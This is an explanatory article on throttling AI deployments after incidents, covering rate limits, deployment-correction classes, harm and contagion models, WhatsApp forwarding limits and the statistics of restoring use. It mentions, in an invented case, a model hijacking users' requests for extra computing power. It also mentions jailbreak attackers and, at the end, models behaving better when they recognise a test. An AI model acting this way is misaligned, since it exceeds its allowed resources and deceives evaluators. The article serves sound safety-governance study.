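# Throttling Deployment Volume as a Response to AI Incidents

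## What throttling is and how it differs from a fix or a withdrawal

Throttling means reducing how much people use a deployed AI system while leaving it available to some of them, or for some purposes. It is one of several ways an operator can respond after its system causes harm. Suppose a language model with millions of users has helped some of them do serious damage, and the company that runs it does not yet know how. The company could try to patch the model, disable one feature such as image generation, cut every customer's request limit to a tenth, stop serving most customers for a while, or switch the model off.

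These options differ in how much the company has to know first. To patch the model, it needs a diagnosis, and then testing to check that the repair works and has broken nothing else. To remove a feature, it needs at least a good guess about where the problem is. It can switch the model off without either, but that ends every harmless use along with the harmful ones. Throttling also works without a diagnosis and keeps part of the service running, but the fault stays in the model, and anyone who still has access can still run into it.

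### What an operator can limit

The simplest limit is a usage cap, which restricts the number of requests, prompts, conversation turns or hours over a set time, per customer or in total. A user cap limits how many people or organisations may use the system. An operator can also limit how many applications outside developers build on a model. A fleet cap, named after vehicle fleets, limits how many copies run at once. For example, a robotaxi company that halves its fleet has throttled its driving software, even if each remaining car drives as much as before.

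Companies that serve language models already have most of the tools for throttling, because they cap usage every day. OpenAI's *Rate limits* is a guide for developers who use its models through an API (application programming interface, which lets other software send requests). It lists caps on requests and on tokens, the word fragments that models process and produce. A customer on the lowest paid tier may send the Astra model 5,000 requests and a million tokens a minute. On the highest tier, the limits are 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens a minute. When a customer exceeds a limit, the server refuses the request with an error code, and the customer's software typically waits and tries again.

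A cap meant to limit harm by reducing total use has to be low enough, for long enough, that people give up on some requests. A cap that takes effect for only a few seconds mostly delays requests, because software retries automatically. OpenAI also sets its limits per organisation and per project, not per person. One customer may be a lone programmer and another an app with a million users, so a cap that the programmer never notices could leave the app nearly useless.

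*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed twenty ways to govern AI models while they run and found published limits of this kind at Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Ansari points out that changing these limits takes no new infrastructure. That makes throttling one of the few responses a company could put in place within minutes. But Ansari rated only whether the tool exists, and a tool built for billing and traffic control may do little against a particular harm.

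### Five classes of response

The idea came into AI governance through *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The report argued that testing before release will miss some dangers, and that others will appear only later, when users find ways to make a released model more capable. Developers therefore need prepared ways to restrict a model that people are already using. The report borrowed its procedure from cybersecurity, where incident response is well established, and drew much of its list of five classes of tools from an appendix that Shevlane and colleagues had published the same year.

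| Class | What the operator changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Who may use the model | Blocking individuals or groups; an allowlist of approved users |
| Access frequency limits | How much use the model gets | Caps on calls, prompts, end users or applications |
| Capability or feature restrictions | What the model can do | Output filters; less memory of earlier text; no retraining by customers; less autonomy |
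| Use case restrictions | What people may use it for | A ban on high-stakes applications; no web browsing or other tools |
| Shutdown | Whether it runs at all | Removal from the market; cutting the power; a moratorium until independent review |

Throttling corresponds most closely to access frequency limits, which O'Brien and colleagues divide into four types. Limit 2a caps the number of function calls (instructions to other software) a model can make in a given time. Limit 2b caps the number of prompts people can submit. Limit 2c caps the total number of end users, and 2d caps the number of applications built on the model. The settings are left open, so a cap can apply per hour or per day, and to each user or across all users.

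The choice between 2a and 2b matters a good deal for agents, models that work through a long task on their own. One prompt can lead an agent to make hundreds of function calls, so a cap on prompts may have little effect on it, while a cap on calls would slow it down. None of the four limits applies to the number of running copies, although that may be the most useful number to limit for agents that work unattended.

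The boundaries between the classes are loose. An allowlist is a user-based restriction, but shutting out everyone else also cuts volume about as severely as an operator can. The 2023 report anticipates that developers will combine the tools. Its follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), keeps the same five classes and treats them as a spectrum.

### A prompt limit that comes back

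O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented case. Company A has long sold access to its Model A without trouble. In response to user feedback, it raises the number of prompts users may send each hour. Some users have been building agents that prompt the model repeatedly, and under the old cap those agents stalled several minutes into every hour. With the higher cap the agents work, and they spread widely as startups package them for ordinary customers.

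Then journalists report that opposition forces are using the agents to destabilise the government of a small country. It also emerges that a worldwide network of agents is hunting for trade secrets about US computer chips, through cyberattacks and targeted phishing emails, and nobody can tell who is directing it. Company A's security team learns about the misuse from the press. The team has a plan for this kind of event. It calls an emergency meeting and brings back the hourly cap on prompts. The cap exempts safety-critical customers whom the company approved in advance, such as emergency services and energy firms. The company contacts the remaining safety-critical customers to discuss switching to other systems, and it informs government agencies and industry partners. Over several months it identifies the attackers and adds tracking and restrictions to prevent a repeat, then lifts the cap.

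The story explains how throttling works but is not evidence that it does. It also assumes conditions that favour throttling. The misuse depended on volume, and the agents stalled below the old cap, so restoring that cap should stall them again. Company A also knew the old setting had been safe, because it had run the model that way for a long time. A company whose model has always run at today's volume has no such setting to return to. The paper suggests frequency limits for harms that depend on quantity, such as mass-produced misinformation, and output filters for harms such as a pathogen design, where a single answer may be enough.

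Their two other invented cases end in full shutdown, after the company considers keeping a few users on in one and does so in the other. In the first, attackers have learned to talk Company C's model past its safeguards. The company considers serving only its approved customers, but drops the plan because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. In the second, a copy of Model D hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power for a task. Once customers mark more than 3 per cent of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic rule cuts off everyone except a small group of essential users. About 15 per cent of that group's answers still have nothing to do with the question, roughly the same rate as when the trouble began. The cut reduces the number of people affected but does not fix the fault. The remaining live traffic does help the security team work out that something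 has hacked the system. With the chief executive asleep, the head of the night shift orders the shutdown.

### Why a company might put off a shutdown

The argument for having tools short of shutdown is that other businesses build products on a model, and some of those products do work that cannot safely stop. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in certain industries a sudden shutdown could kill people or do serious economic damage. In other industries, it breaks customers' applications and drives them to a competitor, which may be less careful. The AI company loses revenue and reputation, and it may be in breach of contract. It therefore has reasons to delay acting or to set the threshold for action too high, and those reasons grow as more people use the model for more sensitive work. A narrower restriction does less harm to everyone involved, so it is easier to impose as a precaution.

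O'Brien and colleagues mention two early shutdowns that fit this account. Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot that had turned abusive, within 16 hours. Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model that made things up, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many people to rely on it. However, two quick withdrawals cannot show that companies with dependent customers act slowly, and O'Brien and colleagues present that slowness as a worry about the future that they have not measured.

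The incentive could also work the other way, since a reluctant company could announce throttling as a cheaper alternative to the shutdown it ought to order. The paper warns of a related danger at an earlier stage, that competition may push companies to release models too soon and rely too heavily on correcting them afterwards. Throttling can also harm the people who depend on a model, because a low enough cap will break an application as surely as a shutdown. This is why Company A's case includes an approved list, and why the paper advises developers and safety-critical customers to agree beforehand on a fallback, whether an older model, ordinary software or human operators. The paper gives separate advice on who should have the authority to act and at what threshold.

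### Similar measures with other purposes

Companies often cap usage for reasons unrelated to an incident. OpenAI says it uses rate limits to prevent abuse, share access fairly and keep its servers from overloading. A company may also tighten the same caps when computing power is scarce, and its customers will see the same error codes as they would after an incident. The company can lift those caps once it has enough servers, but lifting a cap imposed because of harm should wait for evidence about the harm. Outsiders often cannot tell why a cap was imposed unless the company explains it, and a company may have both motives at once.

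Throttling differs from a cautious launch in its timing. A developer that opens a new model to a thousand invited testers has restricted access, but not in response to a problem. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) makes this distinction in its classification of responses to AI incidents, which was built from 9,705 entries in three public databases. It counts a restriction as corrective when an incident or a newly identified risk prompted it, and classifies planned access rules and staged releases as ordinary operations.

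Popchanovska and colleagues also separate limits on a system's features from limits on its use. Removing image generation, for example, ends one kind of use and leaves the rest untouched, which makes sense when the company knows where the harm comes from. Depending on the database, between 19.5 and 25.2 per cent of the records they classified include a restriction of either kind. Those figures don't measure how often companies throttle, because the category for limits on use also includes pulling out of a country and pausing a rollout, and cuts in volume aren't counted separately. The researchers worked from one news article per entry and recorded what the article reported, not whether the response helped.

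The word "throttling" can also mislead because it sometimes means restricting a single user. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" the access of someone it suspects of breaking its rules, which leaves other users unaffected. This is the better choice when the company knows who is responsible. Cutting total volume is for cases where it does not know, or where the fault is in the model and any user might trigger it.

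### Models whose weights are public

All these measures assume that requests pass through a server the operator controls. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such releases as irreversible, because nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards more easily than on a closed model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says these models come with "no undo button". The developer cannot count prompts or users, or reduce the number of either, so O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their framework. Theft of the weights has the same effect. If a business partner holds a copy, the developer can throttle it only if the partner cooperates, so O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require cooperation.

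Most large-scale use of AI runs in cloud companies' data centres, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these companies could help to detect a harmful deployment and shut it off, even when the model is open. This does not help with copies on people's own machines, where, as Ansari notes, controls that depend on a platform lose their force. Open models can also make throttling a closed model less effective. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, major open releases since January 2025 have narrowed the distance to the leading closed models, so a customer turned away by a throttled service may find a fairly close substitute that no operator can throttle.

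## Theory: when less use means less harm

A throttled model still has its fault, so throttling can only help by giving that fault fewer chances to do damage. A short equation shows what those chances are worth:

expected harm = exposure × incident rate × severity

Exposure is the amount of use during which harm could occur, counted here in sessions. The incident rate is the number of incidents per session, and severity is the average damage per incident. A patch or an output filter lowers the incident rate. Cutting a model off from a web browser or a payment system may lower the severity, because a misbehaving model can then do less damage. Caps on usage, users or fleets lower exposure.

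Halving use halves harm only if the other two terms in the equation stay the same as exposure falls, and they may not. A cap can remove sessions that are safer or more dangerous than the ones it leaves, and some harms don't grow in proportion to use.

### Harm at a constant rate

Suppose a company's model is used in 10 million sessions a day, and one session in a million ends in an incident, for a total of 10 incidents a day. If the company halves use, and the sessions it turns away are as risky as the rest, it can expect 5 a day. Over a 30-day investigation, it would avoid 150 incidents, even without knowing their cause.

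Cutting use also gives up a million sessions for each incident it avoids, nearly all of them harmless. That ratio is the same for a cut of 10 per cent as for a cut of 90 per cent. If one incident does more damage than a million average sessions are worth, switching the model off is better than a partial cut, and if it does less, so is leaving the model alone. A partial cut therefore needs another justification. One is that sessions differ in value, so the company can drop the least useful first and keep serving hospitals. Another is that some harm cannot be undone, which matters a good deal in the economic models described below.

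Sessions also differ in risk. If automated agents account for a tenth of sessions and half of incidents, a cap that stops only the agents would cut volume by 10 per cent and incidents by 50 per cent. A cap that mostly drives away casual users could cut volume by much more than it cuts incidents.

### A determined attacker

Suppose one attacker needs 200 requests to get working malware out of the model. A cap of 500 requests a day per user does nothing, because the attacker never reaches it. Even with a cap of 50, the attacker needs only four days, or four accounts. The delay may be useful if it gives the security team time to spot the attacker, but a cap that low would also ruin the service for many honest customers.

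Halving the number of users at random, by contrast, shuts the attacker out half the time. Expected harm therefore halves, although the actual result is either all of the harm or none of it. An attacker with three accounts has a seven-in-eight chance of keeping at least one.

The number of attackers matters too. If there are ten, cutting off a random half of users has about a one in a thousand chance of excluding them all. If each attacker does separate damage, such as defrauding a few people, total harm still halves on average. But if a single success would be a catastrophe, the company loses half its service while barely reducing the chance of one. To prevent that kind of harm, it has to choose who keeps access or make the model refuse harmful requests.

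### Harm that spreads

Throttling is most effective when each incident leads to others. A trick for getting past a model's safeguards could spread as users share it, and so could malicious text that one AI agent emails to another. Epidemiologists describe such growth with the basic reproduction number, the average number of new cases that a first case causes when nobody is immune. *Quantifying the impact of persuasiveness, cautiousness and prior beliefs in (mis)information sharing* (2024) applies the same number to false stories on social networks.

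If each case causes 1.2 more, 100 cases lead to 120, then 144, and the tenth round brings about 620, for a running total of more than 3,200. If the operator halves transmission, each case causes only 0.6 more. The 100 cases then lead to 60, then 36, and the outbreak ends at a total of about 250, so halving transmission prevents more than nine-tenths of the harm.

The threshold for continued spread is an average of one new case per existing case. *The impact of effective participation in stopping misinformation* (2023) gives this result for a simple model in which each person who hears a rumour spreads it, with a fixed probability, to a random number of others. If that probability times the average number of others is below one, the rumour is certain to die out.

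The cut an operator needs therefore depends on how contagious the problem is. Cutting transmission by just over a sixth is enough if the reproduction number is 1.2, but the cut has to exceed two-thirds if the number is 3. In that second case, if the operator only halves transmission, the outbreak still grows by half each round. Operators rarely know the reproduction number in the first days of an incident. Halving use also doesn't always halve transmission, because users may share their trick on an outside forum, and a cap on prompts doesn't slow that sharing.

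### WhatsApp's limits on forwarding

WhatsApp has tried to slow the spread of harmful content by limiting how many chats a user can forward a message to. False rumours about child kidnappers that circulated on the service in India led to the deaths of more than two dozen people, according to *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025). The company could not filter out the rumours because its encryption prevents it from reading messages.

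WhatsApp (2018) announced a test of such limits that July, and in January 2019 it stopped all users from forwarding a message to more than five chats at once. In April 2020, WhatsApp reported that total forwards had fallen by 25 per cent worldwide and added a stricter rule that messages already forwarded many times could go to only one chat at a time. The number of these highly forwarded messages fell by 70 per cent within about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020).

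These measurements are simple before-and-after counts, with no comparison group of users exempt from the limit. The 70 per cent figure is especially hard to interpret because the company introduced the stricter rule early in the Covid-19 pandemic, just after a surge in forwarding, and part of that surge might have faded anyway. The counts also cover messages of every kind. In written answers to Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, WhatsApp acknowledged in 2024 that many of the messages its limits hold back are harmless, and gave that as a reason not to tighten the limits during elections. Mozilla replied that outsiders could not judge whether the limits were strict enough without knowing how the company measured success.

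The stricter rule does at least leave most conversations alone. *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024), which describes a tool for collecting messages that users donate to researchers, puts highly forwarded messages at about 1 per cent of the total in both India and Brazil. Holding back the same rumours with a flat cap on all messages would have inconvenienced far more people.

The best-known attempt to test whether forwarding limits can make a rumour die out is a simulation in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (de Freitas Melo, Coimbra Vieira and colleagues, 2019). The study linked 6,470 public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia through their shared members, then simulated the spread of a message from one random user under forwarding limits of 5, 20 and 256 chats. The lower limits slowed the message by a factor of about ten, or up to a hundred by the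 estimate in the paper's conclusion, but highly viral content still reached the whole network.

This result is partly due to the simulation's design. In the basic version, users who start sharing a message never lose interest, so a limit can delay the spread but cannot end it, and the case in which each sharer recruits fewer than one other cannot be tested. In a second version, de Freitas Melo and colleagues gave the message a limited life. Messages that lasted 100 rounds reached more than half of the users, and those that lasted 150 usually reached nearly everyone. Shorter-lived messages reached fewer people, so delay can prevent harm if a message expires before it spreads widely. About 80 per cent of the real images they tracked lasted no more than two days. But they ran this version only with the limit of five, so the results don't show how much the limit reduced the spread.

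Later data from real users suggest that harmful messages still spread widely under the limits. Liu and colleagues studied messages from 5,953 groups in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, which users donated between October 2023 and June 2024. A fact-checker sorted about 2,000 pieces of highly forwarded content, and the researchers estimated how far each kind had spread. Misinformation, hate speech and propaganda had passed through longer chains of groups, and reached more groups at each step, than other viral messages. The study has no data from before the limits, so it cannot show whether harmful messages would have spread further without them.

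Less exposure may also fail to produce the intended benefit. In *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds*, a field experiment before a presidential election in Brazil, researchers got some users to cut back on WhatsApp. Those users saw fewer false rumours, but their beliefs and political polarisation hardly changed. If the harm is false belief, a 25 per cent fall in forwards could considerably overstate the gain.

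### When users move to something riskier

WhatsApp's forwarding limits are easy to get around. As Gadgets 360 pointed out, users can copy the text of a message and paste it into as many chats as they like. Pasted copies aren't counted as forwards, even though they reach the same people.

Displacement of this sort can turn a cut into a net loss. Let *h* be the expected harm per session on the throttled model (its incident rate times severity), and let *k* be the same figure for whatever people use instead. Suppose the operator removes *C* sessions and a fraction *m* of them reappear on the substitute. The cut avoids harm of *C* × *h* and adds harm of *m* × *C* × *k*. Total harm goes up when

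*m* × *k* > *h*

If every removed session moves to a substitute, total harm rises whenever the substitute is more dangerous than the original. If half of them move, the substitute has to be more than twice as dangerous to increase harm.

Suppose the company halves use of the model with 10 incidents a day, and 3 million of the 5 million lost sessions go to a competitor. If the competitor's product has the same incident rate, and its incidents are equally severe, it adds 3 incidents and the total is 8. If its rate is twice as high, it adds 6 and the total is 11, one more than before the cut. In both cases the throttling company's own records show a fall from 10 to 5, so a regulator that relied on them would call the cut a success.

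The users who could do the most harm may also be the most likely to switch to another model. A student who loses access to a chatbot may do the homework without it, while an attacker halfway through a project has a strong reason to look for a substitute. For attackers, *m* may therefore be close to one, even if it is low for everyone else. However, when the substitute is safer than the faulty model, throttling reduces harm even if every user switches, and the users lose less too.

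### Whether slower use starves learning

So far we have assumed that the incident rate is known. After a real incident, the company often doesn't know how dangerous its model is, and use is one way to find out. Economists have studied the related problem of how fast society should adopt a new technology that may turn out to be harmful. Their answers depend heavily on where they assume knowledge about the harm comes from.

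*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy where each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, meaning that it proves to have many harmful uses. If so, some sectors already using it cannot switch back, and the damage in them continues. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that none is coming. In the paper's numerical example, society initially believes there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, society puts the chance at about 8 per cent.

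A sector should switch to the new technology once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology. The least dangerous sectors should therefore go first, and adoption should start slowly and speed up later. In the example, adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, against 2 per cent for the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because a more powerful technology does more damage when people misuse it, and a short delay gives up little compared with the large gains still to come. This holds only when the potential damage is larger than the technology's output.

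Firms that bear only part of the damage a technology causes will adopt it too early, so Acemoglu and Lensman examine ways to slow them down. A uniform tax across sectors can delay adoption but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt, whereas temporarily barring the most dangerous sectors can. Cutting every customer's usage equally has much the same weakness as the uniform tax, since it may leave the riskiest customers in place.

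The case for patience assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a simplification, but not an unreasonable one, because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They acknowledge in closing that early adoption might teach society something or add to the risk.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) reverses that assumption. In its model, a planner chooses how much AI society uses in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the probability of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible use that the planner allows. Full use is certain to reveal the harm, half use has an even chance of revealing it, and no use reveals nothing.

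A numerical example shows why that matters. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. The planner puts the chance of harm at 30 per cent and does not discount the future. Full use in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4, or −0.2. But it also reveals whether AI is harmful, so the planner can stop if it is and continue if it is not, which adds 0.7 on average. Full use is therefore worth 0.5 over both periods. Half use in the first period is worth only 0.15 in total, because the planner may miss the harm and continue. No use is worth 0.

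In Gans's model, the best choice is always full use or none as long as the planner can reverse the decision. Partial use makes sense when use is irreversible, because early adopters are then stuck with any damage. In that case, an optimistic planner should limit use somewhat, while a pessimistic one may still want a little use to gain information. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, written for general readers, Gans (2024) similarly argued against pausing AI development and for more small-scale experiments, which could reveal harms while people can still limit them.

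Gans's learning rule is as artificial as the one it replaces. In his model, one period of full use reveals everything, which leaves out harms that take years to surface. The model also assumes that somebody notices the harm and tells the planner, but a company that could be hurt by reporting it may not do so.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) addresses this last problem. In its model, a firm develops a technology step by step and learns about its dangers along the way, but keeps that knowledge to itself. Development is irreversible. At any level of confidence in the technology, the firm wants to develop it at least as far as the regulator would like, for example because others bear some of the damage. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn, or how quickly, so it looks for the rule that does best in the worst case.

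Under that rule, the firm pays a fixed fee to take part and nothing more as development proceeds, but it must stop when it reaches a quota. A further tax might distort the firm's response to bad news. If the firm becomes worried enough to stop before the quota, the regulator would want it to stop too. The quota guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, in which nothing goes wrong for a while and the firm becomes just confident enough to continue, although a regulator who knew the same facts would stop it. They show that without a quota, the regulator's losses in such cases can grow without limit.

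The drawback of a hard quota is that it also stops a firm with excellent evidence of safety, since the regulator cannot tell good evidence from wishful thinking. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore let the quota change in response to what the regulator itself learns, but not in response to the firm's own assurances. The quota rises when the regulator becomes more confident or decides that learning more is worth the extra risk, and it tightens when the regulator grows worried.

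These models all concern the spread of a technology, mostly before anything has gone wrong, so they fit an AI incident only loosely. In the models of Acemoglu and Lensman and of Gans, once harm is certain and outweighs the benefits, the best response is to stop use wherever possible, which is closer to withdrawal than to throttling. Koh and Sanguanmoo's quota halts growth but does not reduce what already exists. The models are more relevant when a company has had a few alarming reports and cannot tell whether they point to a serious fault.

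In those days, how much throttling slows learning depends mainly on whether engineers can reproduce the fault in their own tests. If they can, Acemoglu and Lensman's model roughly applies, and the company loses little information by throttling. If the fault appears once in a million sessions, and only with real users, Gans's model applies. Halving use then also halves the number of incidents the company can study, and proving that a repair has worked takes longer. Usually only the company can tell which case applies, and it loses money for as long as the cut lasts. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model suggests that a regulator should see the test results before accepting the company's account.

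## Statistics: how much evidence a cut or a restoration needs

After an incident, an operator has to judge from a handful of events whether its system has become more dangerous. If the operator cuts use, it later has to judge from a run of days without incidents whether to restore it. Both judgements are hard because chance sometimes produces a bad week for a safe system or a good month for a dangerous one.

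### Three incidents instead of one

Suppose a model usually causes one serious incident a week, and this week it caused three. If incidents are rare in any one session, happen independently of one another and keep the same average rate, they form what statisticians call a Poisson process. When the average is μ a week, the probability of exactly k incidents in a week is

P(k) = μ^k × e^(−μ) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. With an average of one, the chance of no incidents is 37 per cent, the chance of one is also 37 per cent, and the chance of two is 18 per cent. That leaves 8 per cent for three or more. A model that hasn't changed at all would therefore have a week this bad about four times a year.

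That 8 per cent is the chance of three or more incidents in a week if the model is still safe, not the chance that the model is still safe. The company also needs to know how likely such a week would be if something had gone wrong. If the true rate has tripled, the chance is 58 per cent.

Once the company cuts use, the calculation has to start from a lower incident rate. *From Software Factory to Solution Factory* (2026) models the failures of AI agents as a Poisson process and proves that if a new check catches a fixed share of them at random, the rest still form a Poisson process with a proportionally lower rate. Turning away sessions at random has the same effect. After a 90 per cent cut, this company should expect one incident every ten weeks, so it has a 90 per cent chance of a clean week even if nobody has fixed anything.

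The formula is unreliable when incidents come in clusters. One attacker may have caused all three incidents in an afternoon, or three users may have copied the same trick. Clusters make bad weeks more common than the formula predicts, so the company should first check for a common cause, which would be better evidence than the count.

### Weighing the two errors

The company can mistakenly cut a safe system, which needlessly takes a service away from people, or leave a dangerous one alone. Many scientific fields accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Under that convention, the company would act on four incidents in a week but not on three, since an unchanged model has four or more in only 2 per cent of weeks. But in about two weeks out of three, the company would fail to detect a model whose incident rate had tripled.

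The 5 per cent convention takes no account of what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the system has become dangerous, and let *L* be the cost of leaving a dangerous system alone divided by the cost of cutting a safe one. Cutting has the lower expected cost when

*p* > 1 / (1 + *L*)

If cutting a safe system and leaving a dangerous one alone are equally harmful mistakes, the company should cut once danger is more likely than not. If leaving a dangerous system alone is five times as harmful, the company should cut once the probability of danger exceeds about 17 per cent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the decision to release a model.

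The company has to combine the count with what it believed beforehand to get *p*. Suppose it thought there was a 10 per cent chance that last week's update had tripled the incident rate. Exactly three incidents are 3.7 times as probable under the tripled rate as under the old one, so seeing three raises the probability of a tripled rate from 10 to 29 per cent. That justifies a cut if *L* is 5 but not if *L* is 2, where the threshold is 33 per cent. A fourth incident would have raised the probability to 55 per cent and justified a cut in either case.

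Both the 10 per cent and the cost ratio are guesses. A company that dislikes the result can adjust them, which is a reason to set them before an incident. The ratio also depends on the response, so a mild two-day cut needs less evidence than withdrawing the model for a month.

### The rule of three

Restoring use raises a different problem, because the evidence is usually that nothing has happened. If the chance of an incident is *p* per session, the chance of *n* clean sessions in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this equal to 5 per cent and solve for *p*. For small *p*, the answer is very nearly

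*p* = 3 / *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no incidents in *n* sessions, the company can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might take that as proof of safety.

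To show that a model causes fewer than one incident per million sessions, a company needs about 3 million sessions without an incident. That takes 3 days at a million sessions a day, or 30 days if the company has cut use to a tenth of that.

The same calculation is much more demanding for vehicles. To show that a fleet has fewer than one severe crash per 5 million miles, its operator needs 15 million miles without one. A fleet of 400 cars that each drive 100 miles a day takes 375 days to cover that distance. If a regulator has the operator halve its fleet, as California did with the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023, it takes 750 days.

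| What the operator wants to show | Clean use needed | Time at full volume | Time after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one incident per million sessions | 3 million sessions | 3 days at 1 million a day | 30 days at 100,000 a day |
| Fewer than one severe crash per 5 million miles | 15 million miles | 375 days with 400 cars | 750 days with 200 cars |
| No more deaths per mile than US drivers cause | 275 million miles | 19 years with 400 cars | 38 years with 200 cars |

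The figure of 275 million miles comes from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, the 2016 RAND Corporation report that made this problem famous. They calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were as safe as American drivers, who were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To show a death rate 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the cars would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take roughly 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot simply "drive their way to safety".

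For common harms, the problem largely disappears. By the same calculation, 1.6 million miles without a reported crash of any kind are enough to show that the cars' crash rate is no higher than the human rate. The 100 cars could drive that far in a month.

Requiring a clean record is also a demanding test for a safe system. Suppose a repaired model causes an average of one incident per 2 million sessions, half the permitted rate. It has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3 million sessions without an incident. If the company allows one incident, it needs about 4.7 million sessions to make the same claim.

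The upper bound is not an estimate of the incident rate. After 3,000 clean sessions, the rule gives an upper bound of one incident per thousand sessions, which would mean a thousand incidents a day at a million sessions a day. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds in later decisions out of caution may backfire, and recommends using everything already known about the risk.

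A cut therefore delays the evidence that would justify lifting it. Collecting that evidence over 3 million sessions carries the same expected harm whether it takes 3 days or 30, but the slower pace gives the operator more time to notice an incident and stop before the next one.

### Adding what the operator already knows

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only a car's mileage. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, also include what engineers believed before the driving began. They cite a calculation that reduces the 275 million miles to 69 million, but only for someone already 90 per cent confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target.

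They also suggest that an operator ask how much more driving is likely to be free of accidents, instead of trying to prove a tiny crash rate for all time. If the operator is 92 per cent sure beforehand that the system has no dangerous fault, then after a period without accidents it can be 95 per cent confident that the next five times as much driving will also be free of them. This allows the operator to restore a fleet in steps. If 200 cars drive for 60 days without an accident, the operator can be that confident about the next 300 days with the same fleet, or the next 150 days with 400 cars.

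Soon after an incident, however, hardly anyone can be 92 per cent sure that the system has no dangerous fault. If the operator is only 50 per cent sure, a table by Bishop and colleagues shows that the clean period supports the same confidence for only a fifth of its length. The 60 clean days then justify 12 more days with 200 cars, or 6 with 400. Most of the case for restoration has to come from the evidence that convinces the operator the repair worked.

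Clean use under a cap may also be poor evidence that full use is safe, particularly if the operator kept its most careful customers and shut out the rest. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) studies how far clean driving in one set of conditions supports a claim about another. In its numerical example, a car has completed 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions. Adding 1,000 from the old conditions raises confidence in its safety only from 84 to 90 per cent, and adding more of them would barely raise it further.

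### Substitutes for waiting

Counting precursors, the lesser events such as near misses that tend to come before serious ones, is a faster way to learn. If a fleet has a hundred near misses for every severe crash, it can test its near-miss rate in a hundredth of the distance, which cuts the 375 days to less than four. But this works only if the ratio stays the same after the repair, and a repair may well change it. Engineers might make a car brake earlier in ordinary traffic, which would eliminate most near misses but not the rare errors that kill someone. Bishop and colleagues describe the link between such indicators and actual accidents as a major unresolved concern.

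Operators can also replay an incident to see whether the repaired system handles it properly. This takes little effort and catches a repair that has plainly failed. With vehicles, however, a changed system changes what happens next. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a safe outcome after a car brakes doesn't prove that it needed to brake. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't, including how other drivers would have reacted, and the answer depends on the model used. Replaying a conversation with a chatbot has a similar weakness, since the user might have rephrased the request after a refusal.

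Simulation can produce thousands of dangerous situations that a car would rarely meet on the road. But the results depend on how accurately the simulator reproduces real traffic, which needs to be checked, and the simulator will leave out hazards its builders never imagined.

For frontier models, the most practical substitute is targeted testing, in which experts try to trigger the fault. Its value depends on how well the test separates faulty models from sound ones. In Kaur's example, a test campaign draws harmful behaviour from 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, so a single campaign that finds no harmful behaviour divides the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. Passing a standard set of 520 prompts barely changes those odds if the harm appears in one answer per thousand.

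Kaur wants developers to measure the 90 per cent figure on a model known to have the problem, which few do. This should be easier after an incident, because the company still has the faulty version. If its testers cannot reproduce the fault in that version, their failure to find it in the repaired one is very weak evidence that the fault is gone.

Testers can also overestimate how much they have tested. If an expert tries a hundred prompts and bases each on the last answer, those prompts together count as one trial. Prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so 520 of them may provide only as much evidence as about 150 independent ones. Kaur also found that the prompts in two popular safety tests resemble each other much more than they resemble 9,089 real user queries. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it does with the public.

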